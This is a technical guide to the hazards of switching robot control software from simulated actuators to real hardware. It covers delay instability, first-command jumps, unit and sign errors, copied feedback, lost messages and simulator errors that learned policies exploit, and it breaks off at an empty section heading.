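# Connecting Simulated Control Software to Physical Actuators: Hazards, Hazard Analysis and the Decision to Enable Hardware

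## What a simulated actuator is, and what changes when a real one replaces it

An actuator is a device that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a thruster, a motor that bends a joint, a valve that opens a pipe, or a magnet that steers a beam. Control software computes the signals. Engineers usually begin developing this software with a simulated actuator, or stub, which is code that accepts the same commands as the real device but has no physical effect. It may return made-up feedback so that the rest of the program keeps running. Stubs are easy to copy, and if a test on one goes wrong, engineers can simply restart it. Eventually they replace the stub with a hardware backend, the driver code that passes the same commands to a physical device. Software that passed every simulated test can then injure people or damage equipment.

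When replacing a simulated actuator with a real one, engineers usually start by establishing how the two differ. They then carry out a hazard analysis, a structured search for a system's hazards, their causes and the measures against them. Next, they add protections and write down who may enable the hardware and under what conditions. Finally, they enable it in stages separated by gates, where work stops until somebody has produced the stated evidence and somebody has accepted it. The order is the same for hand-written controllers, learned policies (controllers produced by training, often in simulation) and AI agents that send commands to machines.

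### One command, followed to the motor and to the stub

Suppose a robot has to move its shoulder joint to 30 degrees, and it runs on ros2_control, an open-source control framework for ROS 2, the Robot Operating System. ros2_control's *Example 7* describes the main program as a loop of three steps. In the read step, the driver gets the joint's angle from its sensor. In the update step, the controller compares that angle with the target, computes a command and stores it in a shared variable called the "command interface". In the write step, the driver sends the stored command to the hardware, for instance as a joint velocity in a network packet. The motor's electronics convert the number into current, the current produces torque, and the joint moves. The next read step gets the new angle, which includes any effect of friction, the load or an obstacle.

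The controller never addresses the motor directly. A separate component loads the driver as a plugin, and ros2_control's *Getting Started* shows that plugin specified in a single line of the robot's description file. Anything that offers the same variables can take the driver's place.

When a stub replaces the hardware, the read and update steps run as before and the command goes into the same variable. The write step has no hardware to send the command to, so the stub copies it into the variable that holds the measurement. On the next pass the controller reads its own command back and computes an error of zero. ros2_control's *Mock Components* calls this "ideal behavior" and says its purpose is to test the "piping" without the hardware. A developer can add a fixed offset to the feedback, or turn off the copying to imitate a connection that has stopped responding without reporting a fault.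 The simulated joints start at zero unless the developer sets another value, whereas a real arm starts wherever somebody left it, which is one source of sudden first movements.

Some stubs do a little more. Synapsys, a Python library for connecting control programs to devices, has a stub that by default returns the command as the measurement, even when the command is absurd. The user can add an artificial delay or supply a function that stands in for the machine. In the library's own example, the function adds a tenth of the command to nine tenths of the old state at each step. A command of 1.0 therefore produces a first reading of 0.1, and the reading takes 22 steps to pass 0.9. This function is already a crude physical model, so there is no sharp line between a stub and a simulator.

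### What each arrangement leaves out

Five arrangements turn up in practice, and the useful way to tell them apart is by what is missing.

| Arrangement | What responds to the command | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stub | Code that copies or invents feedback | Mass, friction, load, contact and usually delay |
| Physics simulator | A computed model of bodies and forces | Whatever nobody put into the model |
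| Emulator | An imitation of one piece of equipment, faithful at its connections | Whatever does not pass through those connections |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Some real equipment, with a simulation of the rest | The real behaviour of the simulated part |
| Hardware backend | The physical device | Nothing physical, but also no pause and no reset |

A physics simulator can connect through the same interface as the stub. One ROS package wraps the MuJoCo simulator as a ros2_control driver, and its developers first wrote it to simulate robot hardware at a NASA Johnson facility. Developers choose how much a simulation includes. The simulated work cell in Intel's *Stationary Robotics Toolkit Vision and Control Simulation Reference Demo* has a Universal Robots arm, a gripper, a depth camera, a table, collision boundaries and objects to pick up, but no person.

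Universal Robots also supplies an emulator of its own controller, URSim, which the maintainers of the company's ROS driver describe in ROS's *Simulation* as "equivalent from the driver's perspective". The driver receives only what travels over the network, so this equivalence is little evidence of how the physical arm will behave. The driver also has a mock-hardware mode built on the ros2_control stub, and the maintainers list four functions that do not work in it. The arm's tool position is not available, one way of sending whole trajectories does nothing, force mode does not respond, and the controller for input and output pins reports a failure because it cannot confirm that a pin changed. Force mode controls how hard the arm pushes, and the stub provides nothing to push against. A team that tests only in mock mode will therefore be using some of the functions most concerned with contact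 for the first time when it moves to the real arm.

GlobalSpec's *Simulation Engineering* defines a hardware-in-the-loop test as one that puts some of the actual embedded hardware into a larger simulation. The test may or may not include moving parts. Even good tests of this kind omit things that matter. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method that covers interactions between components as well as failures, describes a certified flight simulator that used the same production rudder pedals as the aircraft. The pedals kept breaking in the simulator but not in the aircraft. The simulator's software did not reproduce the slight pitch-down as an aircraft comes to a stop, and pilots who did not feel it braked longer and harder.

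The vocabulary for simulated hardware is loose. The Universal Robots driver page calls its mock an "emulator", and Synapsys recommends its stub for hardware-in-the-loop demonstrations that involve no hardware. The Aerospace Corporation wrote its *Space Vehicle Testbeds and Simulators Taxonomy and Development Guide* (2010) partly so that people on the same programme could communicate about which test equipment they needed. Knowing which parts of a test were real is more useful than knowing its name.

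NASA still treats high-fidelity simulation as the next best option when engineers cannot validate software on its target platform, and considers it good enough to check timing-critical operations and recovery from faults. An older criterion from the NASA Office of Logic Design adds two conditions that are easy to skip: the program that passed verification must be identical to the one loaded into the flight computer, and the simulation of that computer must have been correct.

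### How small the switch can be

In Intel's toolkit, the launch flag `use_mock_hardware:=true` selects the stub. Setting it to `false` does not necessarily make a real arm move, because Intel's instructions for the Gazebo physics simulator also set it to `false`. The result depends on which device or program receives the commands. With the Universal Robots driver, the launch commands for URSim and a real arm can differ only in the network address. Other ROS packages make the selection with an if-else statement in the robot's description file, as in ROS's *joint state topic hardware interface*. For the physical Unitree G1 humanoid, Hugging Face's *Unitree G1* gives the flag `--robot.is_simulation=false` and the robot's address. The command that runs a trained policy takes the same flag.

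Chef Robotics' *Testing Conveyor Logic Without Hardware* (2026) explains why engineers deliberately keep the switch from simulated to real hardware small. The company builds robots that put ingredients into trays on a conveyor. An industrial computer beside the belt waits until every robot has finished and then signals the belt to move. Engineers used to need that computer for any test of the full program, so they put a thin layer between the program and its inputs and outputs. They also wrote an emulation driver that imitates the customer's conveyor controller, raising and dropping the stop signal at the right moments. All the code above the layer, including the loop that runs every 50 milliseconds, is the same in emulation and on real hardware, and one `if` branch in `main.py` chooses between the two.

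The engineers make a good case for this design, since a separate test program would have diverged from the production program as people fixed bugs in one and forgot the other. They also say that once the timing of the signals is right, the behaviour is "indistinguishable from hardware". That may well be true of the signals, but the model doesn't include the trays, the belt or any hands near the belt. The better the design, the less a reviewer sees when somebody turns the hardware on, because only one word changes and all the tests still pass. This is a reason to put the decision in writing, separately from the code change.

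In Beam Bots, a robotics framework for the Elixir programming language, starting the program with the environment variable `SIMULATE=1` replaces the real actuator modules with simulated ones. These keep positions within the joints' limits and calculate travel times from the speed limits, but they do not model gravity, inertia, friction, collisions or sensor delay. Even in simulation, the developer must arm the robot, which means giving an explicit command that permits movement, before it accepts any other command. Code that omits this step therefore fails on a laptop. However, the framework's sample test arms the robot and sends it to its home position automatically. The program runs on hardware by default, so the same lines arm a real robot unless the variable or the configuration selects simulation. Arming protects people only if a person does it at the machine after checking that it is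 safe to move.

### Harm, hazard, risk and safe state

A robot arm on a workbench, with a reach of 1 m, can illustrate these definitions. Its software sends 50 commands a second and limits the tip's speed to 1 m/s, and its brakes slow the tip at 5 m/s². The effective mass at the tip is 4 kg, so the tip would hit an object as hard as a 4 kg body moving at the same speed. In a real arm, the effective mass varies with posture and direction, but this example keeps it fixed.

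*Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who draft safety standards, defines *harm* as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. It defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, which would make the arm a hazard from the day it arrives. Leveson and Thomas use a narrower definition that is more practical for deciding whether to enable hardware. They define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. It has to be a state that the designers can prevent and that the machine does not need for its work. "The arm moves faster than 0.25 m/s while the area around it is open to people" meets this definition, but "the arm moves" does not, since moving is what the arm is for. "Brake failure" is a cause of a hazard, and listing it as a hazard tends to hide the other ways of reaching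 the same state.

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC breaks the likelihood down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The same software defect in the bench arm therefore poses a much larger risk when the arm is beside somebody's keyboard than when it is behind a locked fence.

A *safe state* is the condition a machine goes into when something fails, chosen because it does the least harm. It need not be "off". NC State University's *Dependable Systems* (2025), a lecture course, distinguishes fail-stop, where the system shuts down, from fail-safe, where it first moves to a condition that limits further damage. For a stub the two are the same, because no state of a stub can hurt anyone, but a real arm that holds a heavy part overhead may drop it when the power goes. NASA therefore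 advises engineers to consider the hardware's state when they define a safe state for software. A watchdog is a timer that triggers the safe state when fresh commands or signals stop arriving. An interlock physically prevents an action unless some condition holds, such as a closed gate. An independent protection is any limit, interlock or stop that still works when the control software is wrong.

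European law draws a similar line between software and machine. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) counts an assembly with a drive system and at least one moving part as machinery, even if only its software is missing. The bench arm is therefore machinery before anyone loads a program, while a stub is not machinery because it has no moving parts. The regulation does not cover machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories, but this exemption does not reduce their hazards.

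### What the switch adds

The same defective line of code may be present before and after a real actuator replaces a simulated one. The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary* observes that software alone does not typically lead to losses; the setting in which it runs determines which losses are possible. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, during a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. The weapons software contained a rule that substituted another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software launched a live missile from a better position. No component had failed. Had the aircraft carried only dummies, the same rule would have substituted another dummy, and probably no one would have been concerned.

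Of the things a real actuator adds, stored energy is the easiest to measure. A body of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². At its speed limit, the tip of the bench arm has ½ × 4 kg × (1 m/s)² = 2 joules, as much as a 4 kg weight gains in falling 5 cm. At 0.25 m/s it has ½ × 4 kg × (0.25 m/s)² = 0.125 joules, equivalent to a fall of about 3 mm. Cutting the speed to a quarter cuts the energy to a sixteenth, which is the best reason to make the first movements slow.

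The figures are useful for comparing speeds and for sizing brakes or padding, but they are not enough to predict whether a person would be hurt. Two joules delivered to a forearm through a flat padded surface are far less dangerous than two joules delivered to an eye through the point of a screwdriver. The arm can also deliver more than its kinetic energy, because the motor may keep pushing after contact. A force of 100 newtons over a further 2 cm adds another 2 joules, and a hand trapped against the bench cannot move away with the blow. A speed calculation also omits the energy stored in raised loads, springs and compressed air. Nor does it account for how often somebody is near the arm or whether they could get out of the way. Both affect the probability of harm, which ISO/IEC combines with severity to define risk.

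The second addition is people within reach. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of the proposal for the machinery regulation, defined a danger zone as any zone in or around a machine where a person's health or safety is at risk, and an exposed person as anyone wholly or partly inside it. For the bench arm, the zone extends at least 1 m from the base in every direction the arm can turn, and further if the arm holds a tool or might throw what it carries. A developer debugging the program from a laptop on the same bench is therefore an exposed person.

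A real actuator can also do damage that nobody can undo. A simulated collision ends with a reset, so a test suite can crash a virtual arm a thousand times overnight. Developers ordinarily improve software by trial and error, which depends on errors doing little harm, but some errors on a real arm can cause permanent damage. The European Union lists how reversible a harm is among the criteria for its severity, and guidance cited by OPSS, the British product safety office, sorts injuries into four categories partly by whether recovery is possible.

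The developer also loses control of time. In a simulator the clock is often simulated too (Intel's launch commands include a setting for it), so pausing the simulation freezes the program, the arm and a falling object together. A breakpoint in a program that drives a real arm stops only the program. The bench arm is meant to receive a new command every 20 milliseconds, and at full speed its tip moves 2 cm in that time, so any delay lets the tip move farther before the next command arrives. ros2_control's *Controller Manager* calls for as little variation as possible in the timing of the main loop when it controls hardware. NASA requires safety-critical software to respond to an abnormal condition within the time needed to prevent the hazardous event. A stub has no hazardous events, so a test against it cannot show whether the response would have come in time.

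## How a command that is harmless in simulation becomes dangerous on a machine

A control loop that settles smoothly on a stub can swing out of control on a motor without any change to the code. Delay alone can cause this. Other faults come from a wrong number in a configuration file, a crossed cable or a lost message. A line or two of arithmetic shows how serious most of these faults are for the bench arm, which has a reach of 1 m, receives 50 commands a second and has brakes that slow the tip at 5 m/s².

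### Delay

Let *x* be a joint's position error, meaning its current position minus its target. A common controller commands a speed of −*Kx*, so the joint heads back towards the target, and faster the farther away it is. In this example the gain *K* is 10 per second. With no delay, the error obeys

d*x*/d*t* = −*Kx*

and falls to 37% of its previous value every 0.1 s. ros2_control's stub has an option that adds up speed commands to produce a position. At 50 commands a second it removes a fifth of the remaining error on each pass (10 per second × 0.02 s = 0.2), and the simulated joint reaches its target without overshooting.

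On a machine, the joint's speed at any moment is a response to an older measurement. The reading has to reach the computer, the program has to run, the command has to travel to the drive, and the motor has to respond. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes the motor as a low-pass filter on torque commands, which delays them and limits the peak response. If all these delays add up to τ, the equation becomes

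d*x*(*t*)/d*t* = −*K x*(*t* − τ)

Stability ends where the error neither grows nor shrinks, so try the steady oscillation *x* = cos(ω*t*). The left side is then −ω sin(ω*t*) and the right side is −*K* cos(ω*t* − ωτ). A cosine turns into a sine when it lags by a quarter of a cycle, so the smallest delay at which the two sides agree has ωτ = π/2, and their sizes then match only if ω = *K*. The boundary is therefore *K*τ = π/2, and the joint settles only if

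*K*τ < π/2 ≈ 1.57

For *K* = 10 per second, the limit is 157 ms. At that delay the joint crosses its target at top speed, because it is still responding to its position when it was farthest away.

*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives the same threshold for an equation with time scaled so that *K* is 1. There is also a lower threshold, *K*τ = 1/e (about 0.37), above which the error has to oscillate on its way to zero. For this joint, the lower threshold is a delay of 37 ms. Between 37 and 157 ms, the joint overshoots and then settles, which is a useful warning. At 200 ms, by this equation, the joint swings every 0.75 s, and each swing is nearly twice as large as the last, until the joint reaches its speed limit or hits something.

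The 157 ms figure is an upper bound because the derivation assumes continuous measurement and a motor that, apart from the delay, follows every speed command exactly. The bench arm holds each command for 20 ms, which adds about 10 ms of delay on average and leaves 147 ms for everything else. A lower gain tolerates more delay but makes the joint slower, and testing with a stub gives a developer no reason to accept the slower response. If the developer raises *K* to 50 per second, the simulated joint reaches its target in a single pass, which looks ideal, but the real joint would become unstable at a delay of 31 ms. Controllers trained in a simulator without delay can have the same problem.

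Delay also lengthens every stop. The arm keeps its speed *v* until the stop command takes effect and then brakes at *a*, so it travels

*v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*)

In simulation, a stub that copies its commands stops on the next pass. On the machine, at 1 m/s with a delay of 200 ms, the tip travels 20 cm before the brakes act and 10 cm while they work, for a total of 30 cm. At 0.25 m/s the total is 5.6 cm, nearly all of it covered during the delay. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a developer who measured the stop at 0.25 m/s and multiplied by four would expect 22.5 cm at 1 m/s and leave too little room.

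Delay in a physical machine usually shows up as overshoot that never appeared in simulation. It can also make the machine carry out a correct plan at the wrong moment, and for this problem *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) recommends measuring the delay from end to end.

### The first command

Suppose somebody has left the bench arm's shoulder at 1.2 radians, about 69 degrees. The program was developed on a stub whose joints start at zero, and its first position command is zero. On the stub that means "stay where you are". On the arm it means "cover 1.2 radians before the next command", which is a speed of

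1.2 rad ÷ 0.02 s = 60 rad/s

Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives 2.62 rad/s as the maximum for the first four joints of the Franka Research 3, a research arm, so the command requires about 23 times the allowed speed. A drive that does not check commands itself will push the joint as hard as it can. Even at the Franka arm's limits for speed and acceleration, the joint would cover the distance in about 0.7 s, which leaves a person beside it very little time to move. A faster control loop raises the required speed for the same jump, to 1,200 rad/s at 1,000 commands a second.

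A software speed limit may not catch this. If the limiter compares each command with the one before it, it compares zero with zero and lets the command through. It has to compare the first command with the measured position.

Yadunund, in *Robot is forced to 0rad joint positions once hardware interface establishes EGM*, reported this fault in a ROS driver for ABB's industrial arms. Three joints started at 30 degrees. As soon as the driver connected, the arm moved every joint to zero, although Yadunund had entered the true starting angles in the configuration file. One line of the driver set the first command to 0.0 regardless of that file. Yadunund called the behaviour dangerous because the robot worked in an enclosure with many obstacles. The demonstration used RobotStudio, ABB's own simulation software, so a faithful emulator can expose the fault before the driver runs on a real arm, although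 a stub that starts at zero cannot.

The fault can also depend on which controller is running. In *JointGroupPositionController initializes position at zeros*, arianwu (2023) described an Allegro robot hand that kept its position when one type of controller started but moved all its joints to zero when another did. Both controllers used the same hardware driver, so a safe start with one controller is poor evidence that another will start safely.

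ggorjup (2025) supplied a short fix for the ABB driver that copies the measured position into the command when the driver becomes active. The fix also covers the case where an operator switches off the ROS controller, moves the arm with its handheld pendant and switches the controller back on.

Copying the measured position is not right for every arm, however. *More general initialization of state from command* (2026), a change to ROS's trajectory controller, deals with arms that do not track their commands exactly. Suppose a load needs 10 newton-metres to hold it up, and the controller supplies 200 newton-metres per radian of error. The joint then rests 0.05 radians below its command, and that error produces the torque that holds the load. If a restart sets the command to the measured position, the error and the torque both drop to zero. The joint sinks another 0.05 radians, or 5 cm at the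 tip, and each further restart lowers it again. Such an arm should start from its last command, provided nobody has moved it since.

The Franka controller compares the first point of a trajectory with the arm's actual position, so the developer has less to check. If the two are too far apart, the controller reports `start_pose_invalid` and aborts the motion. On hardware without such a check, the fault first becomes apparent when the machine moves.

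### Units, zero points, signs and channels

A stub's output is the same whether a command is in degrees or radians, whichever way the joint turns, and whether or not the cable leads to the right motor. If a program sends 30, meaning degrees, to a drive that expects radians, the command is for nearly five full turns. The reverse error, 0.52 radians sent to a drive that expects degrees, moves the joint by about half a degree. A developer may raise the gain to compensate for the small movement, and that gain will be far too high once someone corrects the units.

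A single software update can change several of these conventions together. Hugging Face's *Backward compatibility* describes one such change in LeRobot, the company's robotics library. Joint positions went from degrees to a scale from −100 to 100. On the small SO-100 and SO-101 arms, the zero position moved from the arm fully extended to the middle of each joint's range, and the shoulder's direction reversed. To convert an old shoulder angle, a user subtracts 90 and changes the sign, so 30 becomes 60 and 40 becomes 50. An unconverted recording of a movement from 30 to 40 therefore replays without error on a stub that copies commands, but on the arm it starts in the wrong place and goes the wrong way. Hugging Face warns that old recordings "will replay incorrectly", and models trained on them need the same conversion.

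A reversed sign is worse than a wrong zero, because it makes the controller enlarge the errors it should correct. The equation for the joint becomes d*x*/d*t* = +*Kx*, so the error grows exponentially. With *K* at 10 per second, an error of 1 mm at the tip would reach 1 m in 0.7 s if nothing limited the speed. With the bench arm's limit of 1 m/s, the same growth takes about 1.4 s.

Europe lost a Vega rocket to this kind of fault in 2020, on flight VV17. Arianespace, which sold the launch, reported that the control lines to the actuators that steered the upper stage were routed and connected incorrectly. Steering commands therefore had the opposite effect. ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17 Independent Enquiry Commission announces conclusions* traces the error to the integration of the stage, and the commission found no flaw in how the design was qualified. A simulation of that design would presumably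 have passed, since the mistake was only in the hardware. Wrong numbers can do similar damage even when the wiring is correct, as the thruster parameters on Japan's Hitomi satellite did in 2016.

Faults can also go undetected in tests on the real machine. FlightGlobal reported on an Embraer 190 airliner whose maintenance staff had reversed the cables to the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, when reconnecting them. Extensive troubleshooting did not find the mistake, and the crew missed it in their pre-flight checks. The investigators also criticised the design, which allowed the cables to cross. An aileron that moves when the pilot turns the control looks correct at a glance, so whoever checks it has to know which way it should move and compare.

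On a small arm, much of this checking needs no motor power. *Sim-to-Real Handoff*, a tutorial on replacing a simulated robot with a real one, tells users to move the arm by hand to its home position and compare the sensor readings with the expected angles, to catch reversed signs and shifted zeros. In its example, though, three of the five joints have a home angle of zero, where the check can't detect a reversed sign. Repeating it in a second position, with every joint well away from zero, would catch those errors. The check also covers only the sensors. Testing whether each motor turns the right way requires moving one joint at a time under power, by a few degrees.

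A joint's measured range can also reveal a faulty calibration. In *Calibrating SO101 is hardware QA*, Espejel says that only the SO101 arm's wrist roll should behave like a full-rotation joint. If the shoulder's measured range is about 4,050 sensor counts, close to a full turn, the user should calibrate it again.

Dividing zero by zero produces NaN ("not a number"), which a stub will copy like any other value. A limit written as "reject the command if it exceeds the maximum" lets NaN through, because any such comparison with NaN is false. The drive's response then depends on how the driver converts NaN into a network packet. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, part of the documentation for a robot simulator, recommends injecting a NaN before connecting any motor and checking that the software rejects it.

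### Feedback that repeats the command

When a stub returns its own commands as feedback, every movement appears to succeed. The skeleton driver in *Sim-to-Real Handoff* works this way, and its demonstration program sends the arm home and prints a remaining error of 0.00. The tutorial later uses zero remaining error as the pass mark on the physical arm, where it does test whether the arm reached its target.

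Suppose the bench arm's tip catches on a clamp 10 cm short of its target. With true feedback, the controller commands 10 per second × 0.1 m = 1 m/s, the full speed limit, for as long as the clamp holds. The tip may shoot forward when the clamp gives way, but the program can detect the error and stop. With copied feedback, the calculated error is zero, so the program records a completed movement and goes on to the next step, which may be to open the gripper 10 cm from the tray.

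Software may still report the last command as feedback after it moves to real hardware. Stepper motors and simple valves often have no position sensor, but whoever writes the driver still has to fill the feedback field, and the last command is the convenient value to use.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, treating a command as evidence of a valve's position contributed to a partial meltdown. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open, and water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* recounts that control room instruments indicated a closed valve, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping. The panel light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile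 Island incident summary 28 Mar 79* concludes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for the valve's position.

The operators did have an independent signal. The pipe downstream of the valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's procedures treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve. They discounted the reading because small leaks had kept that pipe hot for some time. A second measurement helps only if operators know its normal value and faults that shift it are repaired.

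Status messages can be as misleading as positions. While testing the fix for the ABB driver, ggorjup noticed that the driver's connection routine stopped retrying one attempt too early to reach the line that reported failure. So after a timeout, the driver reported a successful connection to a robot that had never responded.

Copied feedback is easy to recognise in a log. Readings from a real sensor are noisy and lag behind the command, so if the commanded and measured positions agree to the last digit, the measurement is probably a copy. A simpler check is to switch off the motor power and send a small command. If the reported position changes, the feedback is false.

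### Limits, friction and contact

Physics simulators move bodies with mass, but many still treat the motor as perfect. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that the commanded torque appears at the joint instantly, and works out how far a real joint departs from it. Let *I* and *D* be the inertia and damping in the simulation, and *J* and *d* those of the real joint. The relative gap between the two responses is

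Δ*P* = (*Is* + *D*)/(*Js* + *d*) − 1

where *s* stands for how quickly the command varies. For slow commands the gap is close to *D*/*d* − 1, and for fast ones it is close to *I*/*J* − 1. Friction, the motor's uneven magnetic pull (cogging) and outside loads come on top as disturbances.

If the damping is right but the real inertia is twice the simulated value, the real joint responds almost exactly as simulated in slow movements but only half as much in fast ones. Low speed is still right for first movements, but a slow test that matches the simulation is weak evidence about fast motion. *Physical AI* similarly notes that, for calibration, slow movements in free space reveal little about how quickly an actuator can respond, and a grasp that never slips reveals little about friction. Fast reversals, controlled pushes and loaded lifts are more informative, within safe limits.

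*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, lists other things that simulators simplify or omit. Static friction holds a joint still until the torque overcomes it, and then the joint may jump too far. Backlash, the play between gear teeth, lets a motor turn slightly before the joint follows. Half a degree of play at the bench arm's shoulder lets the tip move almost 9 mm, and a sensor mounted on the motor does not register this movement. A motor has less torque available at higher speeds, so an arm that can lift a part slowly may fail to stop the same part when it is moving fast.

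Real machines also have limits that a stub does not enforce, and some of them change with position. The first joint of the Franka Research 3 may turn towards the end of its range at up to 2.62 rad/s until it is about 0.9 radians from the end, but at 0.1 radians Franka Robotics' formula allows only 0.44 rad/s. A trajectory that breaks this limit runs to completion on a stub, but the real arm aborts it partway through, perhaps with a part in its gripper and another machine waiting.

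Overheating is a slower hazard. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current, so doubling the load quadruples the heating. Holding a weight in place does no mechanical work, but it heats the motor. A simulated arm can hold a part up indefinitely, while a real one may overheat after several minutes, which a ten-second test won't reveal. The motor's protection then cuts the current and the arm sinks, or, if it has no such protection, the windings burn.

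Physical contact is the hardest part of a robot's behavior to simulate, and it is also how people get hurt. *Closing the Reality Gap* notes that simulators commonly use rigid bodies with simplified surfaces. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 survey, names inaccurate contact models as a key contributor to the difference between simulated and real motion, and adds that some random effects are fundamentally difficult or impossible to represent. Even small errors in the simulated stiffness or friction of the ground can make a controller that works in simulation unstable on a real walking robot.

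A position controller that meets an obstacle behaves like a spring. If the real table is 1 cm higher than the one in the model, and the arm's stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre, the tip presses down with 100 newtons on the table, or on a finger resting there. In simulation, a stub just reports that the tip reached the commanded height.

These faults appear as overshoot, sluggish movement, unexpected slipping or jamming. To distinguish them from program errors, *Physical AI* recommends sending the same sequence of commands to the simulator and the hardware and comparing the responses. It also warns that recordings used to adjust the simulator cannot then show that the adjusted simulator is accurate.

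### Lost messages, restarts and power cuts

A stub usually runs inside the same program as the controller, so there is no connection between them to fail. When an expected command does not reach a real drive, the drive often does not stop immediately.

Franka's *Minimum system and network requirements* describes what its robot arm does when a command arrives late. The arm needs a command every millisecond, and the network round trip, the user's program and the robot's own processing must all fit within that time. If a motion command is late, the robot discards it and extrapolates from the earlier ones with constant acceleration, while for a late torque command it reuses the last torque. The robot stops after 20 lost commands in a row.

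At 1,000 commands a second, a limit of 20 consecutive lost commands allows 20 ms to pass before the arm starts to stop, and a tip moving at 1 m/s travels 2 cm in that time. If a developer copied the same limit to the bench arm, which receives 50 commands a second, the delay would be 400 ms. The tip would travel 40 cm before the stop began and another 10 cm while braking. Drivers should therefore define such limits as a length of time rather than a number of messages.

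Developers sometimes disagree about what a driver does after a lost connection. *Limiting continuous extrapolation in servoThread* (preet-dhir1-ocado, 2024) reported that the client library for Universal Robots' arms set no limit on consecutive extrapolations, so that an arm in the URSim emulator moved a long way after the connection dropped. A developer of the library replied that a lost connection should end the motion, and that extrapolation continues only within the permitted number of missed messages. The exchange did not establish the cause. Two people who knew the code well had not settled the question by reading it, which is a good reason to break the connection deliberately and observe what the arm does.

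Many devices hold their last command, and the effect depends on what the command controls. With a position command, the joint moves to the last target and stays there. With a speed command it keeps moving, and with a torque command it may keep accelerating. A valve told to open stays open. According to UniLabSim's documentation, a watchdog may either hold the last safe target or enter a safe state. For a position-controlled arm in clear space, both options may have the same effect, but a pump filling a tank would keep running if the watchdog held its last target.

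When a program restarts, its variables return to their initial values but the machine stays as it was. A filling program that restarts halfway through a batch may count from zero and overfill the tank. When a stub simulates the tank, the simulated tank also resets to empty, so the count is always right.

Cutting power to the motors causes the reverse problem, because the program keeps running. If somebody presses the emergency stop while the shoulder is following a planned movement at 0.5 rad/s, and releases it two seconds later, the plan is by then 1 radian ahead of the joint. The next command requires the joint to cover that distance in 20 ms, at 50 rad/s. This is the same as the first-command jump, but it happens in the middle of a job, probably with somebody standing nearby after clearing whatever caused the stop.

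### The cheapest test for each mechanism

Testers can find most of these faults before the arm moves under its own power. With the motor power off, someone has to support any joint that would fall, and joints whose brakes lock need the manufacturer's release procedure or an emulator. The remaining tests should take place in clear space, at low speed and with a stop button within reach.

| Mechanism | Cheapest test | Sign of the fault |
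|---|---|---|
| Delay in the control loop | Command a small step, time the gap before the sensor responds, and add that delay to the stub | The simulated joint overshoots or oscillates |
| Long stopping distance | Stop the arm from two different speeds and measure the travel | More travel than the formula gives |
| Jump at the first command | With motor power off, leave the joints away from zero, start the program and read its first command | The command differs from the measured position |
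| Wrong units or zero point | With motor power off, move each joint by hand to two known angles other than zero | Readings are shifted or scaled |
| Reversed sign or swapped channel | Repeat the hand test for the sensors, then move one joint at a time by a few degrees under power | The wrong joint moves, or the right one moves the wrong way |
| Invalid numbers | Inject NaN and out-of-range commands with no motor connected | The value reaches the driver's output |
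| Feedback that copies the command | With motor power off, send a small command | The reported position changes |
| Friction, backlash and wrong inertia | Replay the same commands in the simulator and on the arm, including reversals | The two responses differ |
| Overheating | Hold the heaviest load for the longest time the job requires and record the motor temperature | The temperature is still rising at the end |
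| Excessive contact force | Press slowly on a force gauge placed slightly above the modelled surface | The force exceeds what the task allows |
| Lost messages | Unplug the network cable during a slow movement, first on an emulator | Movement continues beyond the stated time |
| Restart or power cut | Stop the program, move a joint by hand and restart with motor power off; then cut motor power alone during a planned movement and compare the next command with the joint's position | The program resumes from an old position, or the plan has run ahead |

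## What learned policies and AI agents add

A hand-written controller can depend on a simulator's mistakes by accident. Training a controller in the simulator makes this much more likely, because training searches for whatever behavior scores well there, and behavior that depends on a mistake can score very well. AI agents may also write new control programs while the machine is in use, which leaves testers without a finished program to check beforehand.

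### How training finds a simulator's mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a program lets a simulated robot try more movements than any tester could by hand, scores them with a formula called the reward, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring movements become more likely. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026) describe a controller they trained at Apple for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The last training stage ran 16,384 simulated robots at once, for a total of about 12 years of simulated movement, calculated from the published settings.

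Suppose a simulator scores a hundred ways of crouching that would work equally well on the real robot, and each score is off by a random amount. The highest score is then almost certainly too high. If the errors are normally distributed, it is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, or about 4.9 with a million candidates. A longer search can therefore widen the gap between the simulated score and the real one. Actual training moves step by step towards higher scores instead of drawing candidates at random, but a simulator's errors are also systematic, so the same error can raise a policy's score every time.

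*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines an extreme case, a simulator that is itself a neural network, trained on recordings of the four-legged ANYmal D robot. Rebuilt versions of this simulator accurately predicted recordings held back from training, but none of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. When policies trained in the simulator ran inside it, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. In physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. They had moved into states 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the original developers' policy did. The simulator's accuracy on recordings of good walking was therefore poor evidence of its accuracy on the movements that training would favour.

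### Braking power and the humanoid's knees

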